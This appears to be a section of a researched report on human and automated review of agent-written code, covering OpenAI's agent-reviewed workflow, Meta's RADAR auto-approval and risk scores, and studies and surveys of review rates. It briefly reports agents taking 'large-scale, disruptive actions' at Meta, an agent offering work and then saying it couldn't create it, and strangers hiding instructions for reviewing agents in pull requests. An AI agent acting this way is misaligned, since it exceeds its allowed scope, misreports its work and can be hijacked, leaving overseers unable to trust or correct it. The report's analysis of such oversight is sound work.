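OpenAI combined agent review with checks on the running program. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how a team of three engineers, later seven, built an internal product with Codex, the company's coding agent, without writing any code by hand. After five months, the product had about a million lines of code, about 1,500 merged pull requests and hundreds of users inside OpenAI. Lopopolo estimates that the work took a tenth of the time that writing the code by hand would have taken, though nobody built the product a second time to check.

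An engineer describes a task, and Codex writes the change and reviews it. It then asks other agents for reviews, responds to their comments and repeats this until they all approve. People may review a pull request but don't have to. Codex can also start a separate copy of the application for each change, click through it and read its logs. When it fixes a bug, it can record videos of the failure and of the repaired program. Automated rules enforce the architecture, for instance by limiting which parts of the code may depend on which others.

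In an interview, Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo recalls that the coding agent at first gave in too readily to the reviewing agent's comments, so some changes never got through review. The team then allowed the coding agent to postpone or reject comments, and told reviewing agents to lean towards merging and to raise only the more important problems. This got changes through review again, but it presumably also raised the wrong-accept rate, and Lopopolo doesn't say by how much.

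The phrase "0% human review" in the interview's full title is an exaggeration. Lopopolo says that most human review now happens after the merge, when he reads a sample of the code to see where the agents are struggling. A person also decides when to prepare a release, and a person must approve a basic test of the application before it goes out to users. The team can wait until after a merge to correct mistakes because merging doesn't immediately change what users have. Lopopolo says that so few conditions for merging would be irresponsible in a team that produced less code, where mistakes are harder to correct.

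For a time, the team still had to spend every Friday, a fifth of its working week, cleaning up what it called "AI slop." Monperrus thinks developers spend less time than that on review. The team then wrote its preferences down as rules and had agents look for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person can check in under a minute. According to Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), people's verdicts on these repairs are used in the next round.

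The checks OpenAI describes are less independent than StrongDM's. OpenAI's agents wrote the product, its tests, the review comments and the tools for evaluating the results, while StrongDM at least tried to keep its scenarios away from the coding agent. OpenAI's main outside checks were its users and the person approving each release, and Lopopolo doesn't report how many faults they found. The team also started from an empty repository, and he cautions that its results may not generalize without similar investment and that nobody yet knows how coherent such a codebase will remain over several years.

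### Laycock's reply to Houck

Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, also wants to end mandatory review, but she doesn't want an agent to replace the reviewer. She and Houck disagreed on a conference panel, and each then wrote an essay. Houck's came first, in August 2026. He argues that review also spreads knowledge, builds shared ownership and teaches junior engineers how experienced ones think, and that teams would lose these benefits by automating it. He thinks AI should do the routine checking so that human review becomes more valuable. He cites research in which developers said they didn't want AI to merge changes on its own or to take final accountability. That research is good evidence of what developers want, but it doesn't show that automatic merging does harm.

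Laycock (2026) replied in September with *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*. She agrees that teams need all those things but asks why they wait until the code is finished to get them. She argues that engineers should consider alternatives before building one, and that juniors should learn how seniors think by working beside them as they think. She also says teams should design together, turn the important architectural constraints into automated checks, and leave formatting and known security problems to tools. She writes that an AI agent "pretending to be the human reviewer" would only automate a ceremony.

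Her argument fits the shop well, because a short conversation with the accounts team before work started would have revealed the manual correction, while a reviewer would have had to know about it already. Cate's audit also supports her argument about tools. Human reviewers had raised only 5% of the issues that an automated check in continuous integration could have caught, compared with 43% of those that called for judgement.

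However, Laycock offers no measurements of teams that made this change. Two engineers may also agree on a sound design before the work starts and never learn that the agent departed from it, unless an automated check happens to cover that point. Her proposal therefore needs independent tests as much as StrongDM's does.

Houck's essay also contains a practical objection to her argument. He points out that researchers worked out years ago what makes review effective, but teams didn't consistently do it. A team that gives up review for design sessions may neglect those too, and a skipped design session doesn't block a merge the way a missing approval can.

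Laycock would still ask experienced engineers to review some changes, such as those that cross a sensitive security boundary, could cause widespread damage or affect an unfamiliar part of a critical system. She would also have them review any change about which the team says, "I'm not confident about this." That works for doubts about the plan, but not for faults in code nobody has read, because the team has had no reason to doubt it.

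## The case for sending only risky changes to a human

Monperrus and Laycock would both keep human review for changes that could do serious damage, but they mostly rely on people to notice them. Under a middle view, software estimates the risk of every change, people review the risky ones, and an automated process approves the rest.

Sending only risky changes to a human is appealing partly because many human approvals seem to add little. In *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, the web hosting company Vercel reports that people had approved over half of the pull requests there without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes. Vercel argues that most changes in a mature codebase don't need people to agree on what to build, only confirmation that the result works, which it thinks AI does well. Reviewers can read a change carefully and still approve it without a comment,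 so the figures don't show how many of them had checked nothing.

Meta has published the fullest description of such a scheme. Its system, RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), merges some changes that no person has read.

### The pressure at Meta

Meta (2022) once stated its policy as "every diff must be reviewed, without exception." In early 2021, the median diff waited only a few hours for a reviewer, though the slowest quarter could wait up to a day. Meta also tracked how long reviewers spent looking at each diff, so that a push for speed wouldn't lead them to approve diffs without reading them.

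When Meta described RADAR in May 2026, diffs per developer had risen by 51% in a year, the figure Houck cites, and lines of code per diff merged by a person had grown by 105.9%. If both averages apply to the same developers, each was submitting about three times as much code as a year earlier (1.51 × 2.06 ≈ 3.1). Meta attributes more than 80% of the growth to coding agents. RADAR is meant to take the easy diffs out of the queue so that reviewers have time for the others.

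### The route through RADAR

RADAR first sorts diffs by their source. Some come from codemods, scripts that make the same kind of edit in many files. If a codemod is deterministic, someone approves the script once, and its diffs skip both the risk score and the reviewing agent. If a language model makes the edits, RADAR checks each diff. It also checks each diff from a runbook, a predefined procedure for a chore such as deleting unused code. Diffs that a person submits take a separate route.

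Meta treats an automated source as eligible only if its earlier changes merged safely, rarely had to be undone and caused no controversy. For runbooks, RADAR checks the record of the past 60 days. This is a sensible test for a procedure that repeats the same job, but it would reveal less about a general coding agent whose tasks keep changing. Each runbook also has a daily limit of between 10 and 2,000 diffs, which restricts the damage a faulty one can do before somebody notices.

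RADAR won't approve any change, whatever its source, to open-source code, code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (the American law on company accounts), or anything that needs an additional review. A change's author must have an engineering or data role, or more than ten diffs in the past year. The author must also belong to an on-call rotation, the group that responds when something fails. Software engineering interns have to wait 60 days to qualify.

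Meta then uses the Diff Risk Score, a model's estimate of how likely a diff is to cause an incident, to remove the riskier candidates. A threshold at the 50th percentile lets the safest half of diffs qualify, and one at the 5th percentile lets only the safest 5% qualify. In the organisations whose settings Meta describes, the threshold is the 50th percentile for runbooks with a good safety record and the 20th for other AI bots, while the default for diffs from people is the 5th. One organisation has relaxed the threshold for bots so far that the score effectively blocks none of their diffs, which leaves the judgement to the reviewing agent.

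If an engineer has an agent write a feature and submits it under her own name, Meta would presumably treat the change as human-authored, and few diffs in that category qualify to skip human review. The generous thresholds are for narrow, repetitive chores. Meta acknowledges that people use AI for diffs it counts as human-authored, so its two categories don't cleanly separate agents' code from people's.

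The reviewing agent, a language model, reads the remaining diffs. It looks for safe signals, such as unused code being removed, extra logging, better error handling or updated tests. It also looks for risk signals, such as a change to business logic that calls for human judgement. A single risk signal sends the diff to a person. If a diff changes what the program does, the agent must also judge that it is correct and low-risk enough to skip human review. The agent can approve a diff only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10 for every change in it. This cut-off may be less strict than it sounds, because a model that rates its confidence at 8 isn't necessarily right 80% of the time. To find out how often it is right, Meta would have to compare the ratings with how the changes turned out.

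Deterministic checks, including continuous integration, must also pass before RADAR merges anything. A bot's diff then waits for a set period, during which a person can reject it. A person's diff can pass at two levels. At the first, the author may merge it immediately and a colleague reviews it afterwards. At the second, which has stricter criteria, nobody has to review it. The author can always wait for a human reviewer instead.

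RADAR would probably send the online shop's month-end fix to a person because the fix changes business logic. It might do so even earlier because of the rule about company accounts.

### Where the risk score comes from

Meta (2025) applied the score to code freezes, periods such as the week of holiday shopping when teams stop making changes to avoid outages. Scoring each change lets a team block only the riskier ones. During one event in 2024, developers merged more than 10,000 changes that a full freeze would have stopped, "with minimal production impact." By August 2025, Meta had 19 uses for its risk tools.

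*Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) explains how the score works. An earlier version was a statistical formula based on about a dozen facts, such as how many files the diff touched, whether those files had been involved in an incident before, and how many diffs the author had already merged. Its successor is a language model that reads the diff's title, code and test plan. The researchers trained it on past diffs labelled 1 if they had caused a serious incident and 0 if they hadn't. A new diff's score is the probability the model assigns to the label 1.

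Meta's labels for which changes caused faults are unusually good because experts investigate every serious incident and identify its cause. Most researchers who study defect prediction guess which change caused a fault from the change that later fixed it.

Meta illustrates the score's value with an example in which flagging 10% of diffs catches 60% of those that cause incidents. Suppose 100 of 100,000 diffs cause an incident. The 10,000 flagged diffs then include 60 of the 100, a rate of 0.6%, and the other 90,000 include 40, a rate of about 0.044%. Before any review, a flagged diff is therefore 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one.

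The published measurements are less favourable. Abreu and colleagues tested the models on 181,052 diffs from one part of Meta, 305 of which had caused serious incidents. When each model flagged the riskiest 10% of diffs, the formula caught 27.9% of the incidents and the best language model caught 42.3%. When each flagged the riskiest half, the figures were 84.6% and 88.5%. The table applies the language model's results to the same 100,000 diffs.

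| Group | Diffs | Diffs causing incidents | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration: riskiest 10% | 10,000 | 60 | 0.60% |
| Illustration: the rest | 90,000 | 40 | 0.044% |
| Measured: riskiest 10% | 10,000 | about 42 | 0.42% |
| Measured: the rest | 90,000 | about 58 | 0.064% |
| Measured: riskiest half | 50,000 | about 88 | 0.18% |
| Measured: safest half | 50,000 | about 12 | 0.023% |

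If people reviewed only the riskiest tenth of diffs, they would never see most of the ones that cause incidents. A team that relies on the score therefore has to flag much more than a tenth, or add other filters, as RADAR does. Even the safest half contains about 12 of the 100 diffs that cause incidents, and the exclusions, the reviewing agent and the tests have to stop those.

The risk model in *Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) came close to the illustration's 60%, but it had to flag 27.3% of diffs to do so. On the same historical data, lists of sensitive files drawn up by Meta's experts would have caught only 38% for the same number of diffs flagged.

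The score also worked well in practice. During the winter 2023 code freeze, Meta held back 16% of diffs and let developers override the block if they gave a reason. Developers merged 42% more diffs than in the previous year's freeze, with 52% fewer outages, or about a third as many outages per diff. Other things may have changed between the two winters, so the score may not account for all of the improvement, but the improvement is large and was measured in real outages under heavy traffic.

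The score may not work as well on agents' code. The test data came from July to October 2023, before agents wrote much of Meta's code. An author's experience may also be a weaker predictor of risk when the listed author didn't write the code. Abreu and colleagues warn that the models may perform worse over time and may need retraining. A percentile threshold doesn't protect against this. If agents made every diff riskier, there would still be a safest half, but it would be riskier than before.

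Amazon's Prime Video has tested a similar model. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that 93% of the commits the model flagged were risky and that it caught 79% of the risky ones. About 5% of the company's commits had caused incidents. At that rate, 1,000 commits would include about 50 bad ones, and the model would catch about 39 of them and miss 11. The test used past data, and the researchers had not yet tried the model during live events.

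### What the incident figures compare

By the time Meta published its results, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs, as many as 25,000 in a day, and merged 331,720 of them. Developers reverted, or undid, RADAR's diffs at a third of the rate for other diffs. Production incidents occurred at one fiftieth of the rate for other diffs.

RADAR left risky diffs, sensitive diffs and those that change business logic to people, so its results do not show that automated review is fifty times as safe as human review. The diffs it kept were less likely to cause problems, whoever reviewed them. Meta acknowledges that it did not assign diffs at random. In discussing how review spreads knowledge among engineers, it also describes RADAR's diffs as qualitatively different from those that people typically review.

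The risk score alone doesn't explain a ratio of one fiftieth, since the safest half in the table has about an eighth of the incident rate of the riskiest half. The other filters presumably explain much of the remaining gap, because deleting unused code seldom brings down a service. Reverts also fell much less than incidents did. If RADAR's diffs were simply more correct, both should have fallen roughly as far, so the difference suggests that many of these diffs would do little harm even when they are wrong.

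The denominator of both ratios is also a problem, because Meta uses the diffs that RADAR reviewed, including about 204,000 that RADAR didn't merge. Some of those may never have been merged, so they couldn't have caused an incident. Others may have been merged after a person read them.

None of this defeats the middle view, because it doesn't depend on machines reviewing as well as people do. Meta gives no count of incidents, but about 17 in 10,000 diffs caused one in Abreu and colleagues' data. At that rate, 331,720 ordinary diffs would cause about 560 incidents. At one fiftieth of that rate, the same number would cause about 11, which is all that even a perfect human reviewer could have prevented by reading every diff RADAR merged. This estimate is rough because the rate comes from 2023 and from one part of the company, but it would have to be far too low for reading all those diffs to look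 like a good use of engineers' time.

Meta adds that experts examined the incidents by hand and apparently concluded that a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. This is more direct evidence than the ratios of how the system compares with human reviewers, though Meta was judging its own system in hindsight.

The argument covers only the harm that Meta counts. Meta notes that engineers may fix a regression without anyone declaring an incident, that some reverts are precautionary, and that it can be hard to tell which of several changes caused a failure. Meta didn't measure whether the code becomes harder to maintain. A sales report with slightly wrong totals would probably never appear in the incident figures, so these results provide very little evidence about defects that go unnoticed.

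Meta has weaker evidence for its claim that loosening the risk threshold did not reduce safety. RADAR's approval rate reached 60% after Meta moved the threshold from the 25th percentile to the 50th. To support the claim, Meta would have to give separate rates for before and after the change, but it cites the same figures of one third and one fiftieth, calculated over all 535,290 diffs. It ran no statistical test on this question and says that other parts of the system may have changed at the same time.

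Reports from other parts of Meta are less positive. According to TechSpot, internal posts said that major technical and security incidents had risen 40% from the previous year. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* cites a June post by the chief technology officer saying that changes to internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220%, while new or upgraded features for users had risen 36%. An April post complained of unchecked agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute."

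Nothing in these reports connects the incidents to RADAR. If the figures cover the same systems, incidents per change fell by more than half. But users are affected by the total number of incidents, which can rise even while automatically approved changes remain very safe, because agents also increase the number of riskier changes outside RADAR.

### A reduction of more than 100%

Meta also reports that RADAR cut the median time from publishing a diff to closing it by "over 330%." A time can't fall by more than 100%, and the results give no hours or minutes that would clarify the figure. Most likely, diffs that people reviewed took 330% longer than RADAR's, or 4.3 times as long, which would mean RADAR's took about 77% less time. If Meta meant 3.3 times as long, the reduction is about 70%.

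Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* reports that AI approval at the software company Customer.io cut the time to merge from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes, a reduction of 84%. Giving both times lets readers check the percentage, which would be 536% if the time saved were divided by the new time instead of the old one.

RADAR's other speed result makes sense as reported. The median time its diffs spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower than for diffs that people reviewed. This improvement is much smaller than the headline one, so RADAR's effect on the review queue may be more modest. Both results also compare easy diffs with harder ones, which would probably have taken longer under any system.

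Meta compared speeds using difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over time and assumes that they would have changed in parallel without the intervention. Meta doesn't give the full specification of its model, so outsiders can't check that assumption. It also notes that removing easy diffs from the queue may change how fast the rest move, which would make the comparison even harder to interpret.

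### More attention for the risky changes

On the middle view, people will examine risky changes more closely once they no longer have to read the safe ones. RADAR's results don't test this, but a separate experiment at Meta comes close to doing so. In *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues randomly assigned 15,794 diffs from the riskiest 5% to ordinary review or to review with an extra recommended reviewer. In the second group, an author who tried to merge without a suitable reviewer's approval saw a warning, which they could dismiss by giving a reason.

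The extra reviewer made some difference. Reviewers left 6% more comments, and authors abandoned 13% more of their diffs. The share of diffs whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by nearly 10%. The time from publication to merging increased by only 0.45%. But reviewers also spent only about 1% more time looking at the diffs, and they didn't reject significantly more of them.

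Because Meta assigned the diffs at random, this experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than anything the company has published about RADAR. However, the researchers measured signs of careful review and did not report whether incidents fell. The risk score is a doubtful measure of success because the diffs' authors knew that a lower score would remove the warning. They may have made the change safer, or just altered whatever had raised the score.

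Meta could test what human review adds to low-risk diffs that have already passed every automated check, which the published ratios don't measure. It could send a random sample of the diffs RADAR would approve to human reviewers and compare the results with those for diffs approved by RADAR alone. Incidents are so rare in this group that the trial would have to count reverts and later bug fixes instead.

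### Versions outside Meta

Much of RADAR depends on conditions that most companies lack. Meta keeps its code in one large repository with standard tools, extensive automated testing and gradual releases. It also has years of investigated incidents to train a risk score on. Meta warns that a similar system may not do as well elsewhere, and for confidentiality reasons it hasn't released the data or exact dates that outsiders would need to check its results.

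A public version is nonetheless under way. PyTorch (2026), the open-source machine-learning project that began at Meta, announced in May that it would build its own version of RADAR. According to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026), the resulting system, GreenLight, lets an AI reviewer approve pull requests from the project's maintainers. Limiting it to maintainers avoids much of the danger that Monperrus left unsolved, in which a stranger hides instructions to the reviewing agent in a pull request. But GreenLight therefore does less to help with strangers' submissions, which take up so much of volunteers' time.

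PyTorch has also said it would consider merging unreviewed code if a person has reviewed the verifier, the program that checks the code. The reviewer then reads the verifier instead of the code, which makes sense when the verifier is much shorter and covers everything that matters.

Other companies give the reviewing agent different instructions. Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* describes specialised reviewers for areas such as database migrations and software dependencies. Each must consider what users would see break if the change were wrong, and may not comment on matters such as naming. This rule spares engineers many trivial comments, but it also excludes some comments about maintainability, a category that made up at least half of human reviewers' comments at Microsoft.

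Results from these smaller schemes need even more caution than Meta's. Bates reports no production incidents in the first 500 pull requests that AI approved at Customer.io. At the incident rate Abreu and colleagues found for ordinary diffs at Meta, 500 changes would cause fewer than one incident on average, and there would be a 43% chance of none. Five hundred changes without an incident are therefore too few to tell whether automated approval works well or adds nothing.

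## How much review agent-written code receives

Meta's RADAR lets a change skip human review only after it passes a series of filters. Few teams have anything similar, so whether a person reads an agent's change depends mostly on the project's rules and on how much time its developers have. Several groups of researchers have tried to measure how often people review agents' changes, mainly using GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code and anyone can see their pull requests and comments. Their results differ widely, largely because they count different things as a review.

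### Agent-written changes in popular projects

The lowest review rates come from *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026). The paper examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in AIDev, a public collection of more than 932,000 pull requests. All 33,596 came from projects with at least 100 stars, which are bookmarks that roughly show a project's popularity. No review was recorded for 20,621 of them (61.4%), and another 7,625 had comments only from reviewing agents. In total, 84% had no recorded human participation. People took part in the remaining 5,350, and an agent also commented on three quarters of those.

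Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if someone read and silently approved it, so the 84% may include changes that people did read. They also include pull requests that maintainers rejected or hadn't yet decided on, so some of the unreviewed code never went into use.

Maintainers merged many pull requests that had no recorded review. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) reports that they merged 71.5% of the same 33,596 pull requests, or about 24,000. Only 12,975 of the 33,596 had a recorded review of any kind, so even if all of those were merged, at least 11,000 others were merged without one. By the same reasoning, at least 18,600 of the merged pull requests, or 78%, had no recorded comment from a person.

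### People's code in the same projects

Duma and colleagues examined whether agents' code gets less attention than people's by comparing the two in projects that had both. Each percentage in this table is a share of all the pull requests in its column.

| | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 2,781 (28.9%) | 1,924 (34.5%) |
| Comments from agents only | 3,939 (41.0%) | 1,932 (34.7%) |
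| Comments from people only | 552 (5.7%) | 920 (16.5%) |
| Comments from both | 2,344 (24.4%) | 798 (14.3%) |
| Any recorded human participation | 2,896 (30.1%) | 1,718 (30.8%) |

In these projects, 71.1% of the agent-written changes had a recorded review, compared with 65.5% of the human-written ones. People took part in about 30% and 31% respectively. The comparison doesn't adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes, but it provides no evidence that people checked agents' code less often than their colleagues' code.

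The low figures for the whole collection must then come mostly from the other projects. Subtracting the shared projects leaves 23,980 agent-written pull requests, of which 74% had no recorded review and only 10% had one from a person.

Many of those may come from projects with hardly anyone to review code. *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (Raida and Hou, 2026) covers 25,264 agent-written pull requests opened between May and July 2025 and later merged or closed. Projects with one to five contributors averaged about 50 of these pull requests each, while larger projects averaged six or seven. The median in every size group was only one or two, so a few very small projects produced a large share of the total. A developer working alone has no colleague to ask for a review, whether a person or an agent wrote the code.

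Instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, made up 25.9% of human comments on agent-written changes and 1.6% of those on human-written changes. Duma and colleagues identified these comments with rules that look for an agent's name together with a command such as "fix" or "rebase." They checked 800 comments by hand and found that the rules had sorted 96.5% of them correctly.

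People wrote about 43 comments per 100 agent-written pull requests and 74 per 100 human-written ones, not counting those instructions or messages to other automated tools. But they took part in both kinds of pull request equally often. Both comment counts overstate the amount of review because they include remarks such as "thanks" and "LGTM."

People who give an agent instructions may still have read its code carefully. Someone who tells an agent to handle an empty order list has presumably noticed that the code doesn't, and might have written "this fails on an empty list" to a human author. Some of the difference may therefore be in how people phrase their criticism rather than how closely they read.

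### One person as both author and reviewer

Raida and Hou found a person involved in nearly every change. This seems to contradict the 84% without human participation, since that figure comes from the same collection. In 19,488 of the pull requests they studied, a single developer both reviewed the agent's work and committed code. In another 2,476, one person reviewed the work without changing anything. Together these are about 87% of the total, though the paper gives 88.7%.

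Raida and Hou count anyone who committed code, commented, or merged or closed the pull request as a participant. Someone usually has to merge or close it, so almost every finished pull request has at least one participant, even if nobody discussed it. Their figure is therefore weak evidence of how many changes someone read, but it does show that a second person seldom took part. Raida told Help Net Security, in *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents*, that in small projects with more than 30 agent-written changes, most of those changes still had no second participant. The developers on these projects produced more code with agents but didn't bring in more reviewers.

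Often the only person who reviews agent-written code is the one who gave the agent its task. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) analysed another collection of pull requests and found that the developer who had started the agent was the only reviewer for 40.1% of the agent-written ones. The corresponding share for human-written pull requests was 21.5%.

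It isn't obvious whether a developer who reviews the work of an agent she started counts as an independent reviewer. If the shop's team lead asks an agent to fix the sales report and then reads the result, she is reading code she didn't write, as a senior engineer would with a junior's work. She might well notice a clumsy loop. But she also wrote the task description, so she won't notice if it left out something she doesn't know, such as the accounts team's manual correction. Agarwal and colleagues found that independent review is more common for agent-written changes than for human-written ones if the developer who started the agent counts as a reviewer, and less common if that developer counts as the author.

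GitHub's records don't always show whether an agent wrote the code in a pull request. The author is clear when an agent opens the pull request from its own account, but developers also submit agents' code from their own accounts. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that over half of the review comments it collected on agent-written changes were on pull requests submitted by developers in this way. A study that identifies agents by account name would count all of these pull requests as human-written.

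### More discussion of fewer changes

Another result seems to suggest that people examine agents' code more closely than human code. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, where a conversation is a thread of comments attached to particular lines of code. Conversations had 11.8% more rounds when people reviewed agents' code than when they reviewed human code.

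However, this average leaves out pull requests that nobody commented on, so a project could ignore nine out of ten agent-written changes and still have a high average if it discussed the tenth at length. Only 6,519 of the conversations, or 2.3%, were human reviews of agents' code. The difference is also small in absolute terms. Conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 rounds, so 11.8% more is about 1.97, or about one extra round in every five conversations.

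More comments don't necessarily mean closer review, either. In one 16-turn thread, an agent offered to move part of its work to a separate pull request, but when the reviewer asked where it was, the agent replied that it couldn't create one. Of the conversations about agents' code, 17.5% ended after the opening human comments with a related change that the project kept, compared with 47.6% of those about human code. Some others led to a change only after more discussion with the agent. Zhong and colleagues also identify who wrote the code by the account that opened the pull request, so some of the code they count as human-written probably came from agents.

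In the same collection, agents began 928 conversations about agents' code, and in 94% of them the agent was commenting on its own work. These conversations are too few to show how common self-review is, because GitHub has no record of the checks agents make before they open a pull request.

### Changes since mid-2025

The AIDev figures are also getting old. At least three quarters of the 33,596 pull requests date from May to July 2025, when coding agents that submit their own pull requests were new. Agarwal and colleagues followed projects for longer and looked only at merged changes. In mid-2025, over half of the agent-written changes had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the share for human-written changes, which stayed at about 14%.

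Agarwal and colleagues think this happened because projects were willing to merge agents' work unchecked at first, then began to follow ordinary practice. The mix of projects may also have changed, if larger teams with stricter rules started using agents later. They contrast their result with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less as they got used to agents' code. Both trends could be real, because a project can review more of its changes while giving each less attention.

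More recent data from AI developers show a similar pattern. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined open-source projects from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. They used a stricter definition than most, counting a merged pull request as reviewed only if someone other than its author had submitted a formal review. From late 2025 to June 2026, about 80% of merged pull requests without detectable AI use were reviewed, as in early 2024. The rate for those with detectable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower.

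That gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the results by contributor, so it seems to come from people who submit a large number of changes. Review was rarest for 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, usually with automation. People reviewed fewer than 30% of those changes, or about 40% in projects that were active throughout the study. Such accounts had less review than others even in early 2024, when people reviewed about 50% of their changes. The researchers chose these accounts for their volume, not for evidence of AI use.

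Comments per line fell much further than the share of changes reviewed. By June 2026, human reviewers were leaving 64% fewer comments per thousand lines on changes with traces of AI use than they had left on all changes in early 2024, and 54% fewer on other changes. Over the same period, the median regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. If these averages apply to the same projects, reviewers were writing about as many comments as before, or slightly more, but on nearly three times as much code. Generated code may contain more routine lines that need no comment, so the drop doesn't prove that reviewers read carelessly. Even so, a steady review rate of 80% is not enough to show that code is reviewed as closely as before.

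### Surveys of companies

Most companies keep their code private, so outsiders have to rely on what employees say. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe for a November 2026 report sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code review tool. Of those surveyed, 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review the code those agents had written (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders*).

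In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 29% of respondents work in organisations that combine self-review with this manual review (47 + 82 − 100). Self-review is therefore often an extra step before a person looks at the code, which is much less worrying than self-review as the only check.

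Describing their manual reviews, about 58% of respondents said they understood a change's intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

Teams that want people to review only risky changes may have trouble identifying them. In the survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers didn't consistently know which changes needed closer scrutiny. Review standards were also uneven, with 14% saying their organisations had clear rules for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently, and 42% saying each team decided for itself.

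CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in these results, because companies that distrust self-review and have overworked reviewers are its likely customers. Respondents also gave their impressions of their workplaces rather than counts of pull requests, so a developer who skims most changes might honestly say that the team reviews them all. The survey is decent evidence that self-review is common in companies, but weak evidence that 82% of them examine AI-generated code properly.

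### Statements from AI laboratories

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which all build coding agents, have said that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to statements cited by Bodkin and colleagues. All three have described some human involvement, but their descriptions don't show what share of the code people review.

In April 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn. Engineers had to approve this code, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), but that doesn't show how much of it they read before approving it.

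Anthropic reported that, as of August 2026, its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, on a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI. Leading means that the AI completes most of a task from a broad request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all three without understanding the output. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has placed the company on the third of a series of steps in AI adoption. At that step, automatic reviews are among the main safeguards, and people intervene only in exceptional cases.

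OpenAI has published figures on how often researchers have to intervene in agents' work. These come closer to measuring attention, but a researcher who intervenes may have understood the code or may only have seen that an experiment failed. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at the company, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." He was describing only his own habits, but this is one of the few direct statements on whether anybody reads the code.

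The laboratories' open-source projects, which Bodkin and colleagues could measure, aren't a reliable guide to this internal work, because companies may have reasons to hide how much of their public code AI wrote. None of the laboratories' statements gives the share of agent-written changes that someone other than the agent's operator reads before the merge.

### What merge rates measure

Researchers can't easily observe how reviewers read code, so they often look at whether maintainers accept agents' changes. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code to 567 human-written ones from the same developers and projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of the agent-written changes and 91.0% of the human-written ones. Of the accepted changes, they merged 54.9% of the agent-written ones and 58.5% of the human-written ones without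 revision. When changes needed revision, the amount of work was similar for both groups.

The comparison is well matched and suggests that maintainers found the agent's changes nearly as acceptable as their authors' own. Among the agent-written changes that needed revision, the most common reason was to fix bugs, at 47.7%, so people or tests were evidently catching some faults before the merge. But a change merged without revision may still have contained a fault that nobody looked for.

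An agent's merge rate depends on both the quality of its code and the strictness of the people accepting it, so it can't be used to judge either one without separate information about the other. If 20 of an agent's 100 changes are wrong, a team that rejects only those has a merge rate of 80%, while a team that merges everything without reading it has a merge rate of 100% and appears to have the better agent.

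Merge rates and decision times differ between agents. In the AIDev data, Nachuma and Zibran found that maintainers merged 82.6% of the pull requests from OpenAI's Codex and 43.0% of those from GitHub's Copilot. The median decision took under an hour for Codex and 13 hours for Copilot. Codex may write better code, but its users may also work in projects with fewer rules, or check its work before opening a pull request.

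Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 717 agent-written pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars. Of the 353 that were rejected, 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as a failing test or a reviewer's comment that the change didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for other reasons, such as duplicating existing work or because everyone had stopped responding. The remaining 33.1% had no visible explanation. Treating the rejection rate as an error rate would therefore blame agents for many decisions that had nothing to do with their code.

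Acceptance was just as hard to interpret, because a flawless change and an unread one would both be merged quickly and without discussion. In 79.1% of the 364 merged pull requests, Peralta and colleagues found neither agent revisions prompted by feedback nor corrections by a reviewer. The agents differed greatly here too. Reviewers visibly influenced 29 of the 49 merged changes from Copilot but only one of the 167 from Codex.

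Merge rates can't show whether a second reviewer helps. Raida told Help Net Security that projects merged 81.2% of the changes handled by one person and 80.3% of those handled by several. If the second reviewer is there to catch faults, fewer should remain after the merge, but the data don't cover later bug fixes or reverts. The work also differed, since new features were the most common type of change handled by one person and bug fixes were the most common type handled by several.

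### Data that would settle the question

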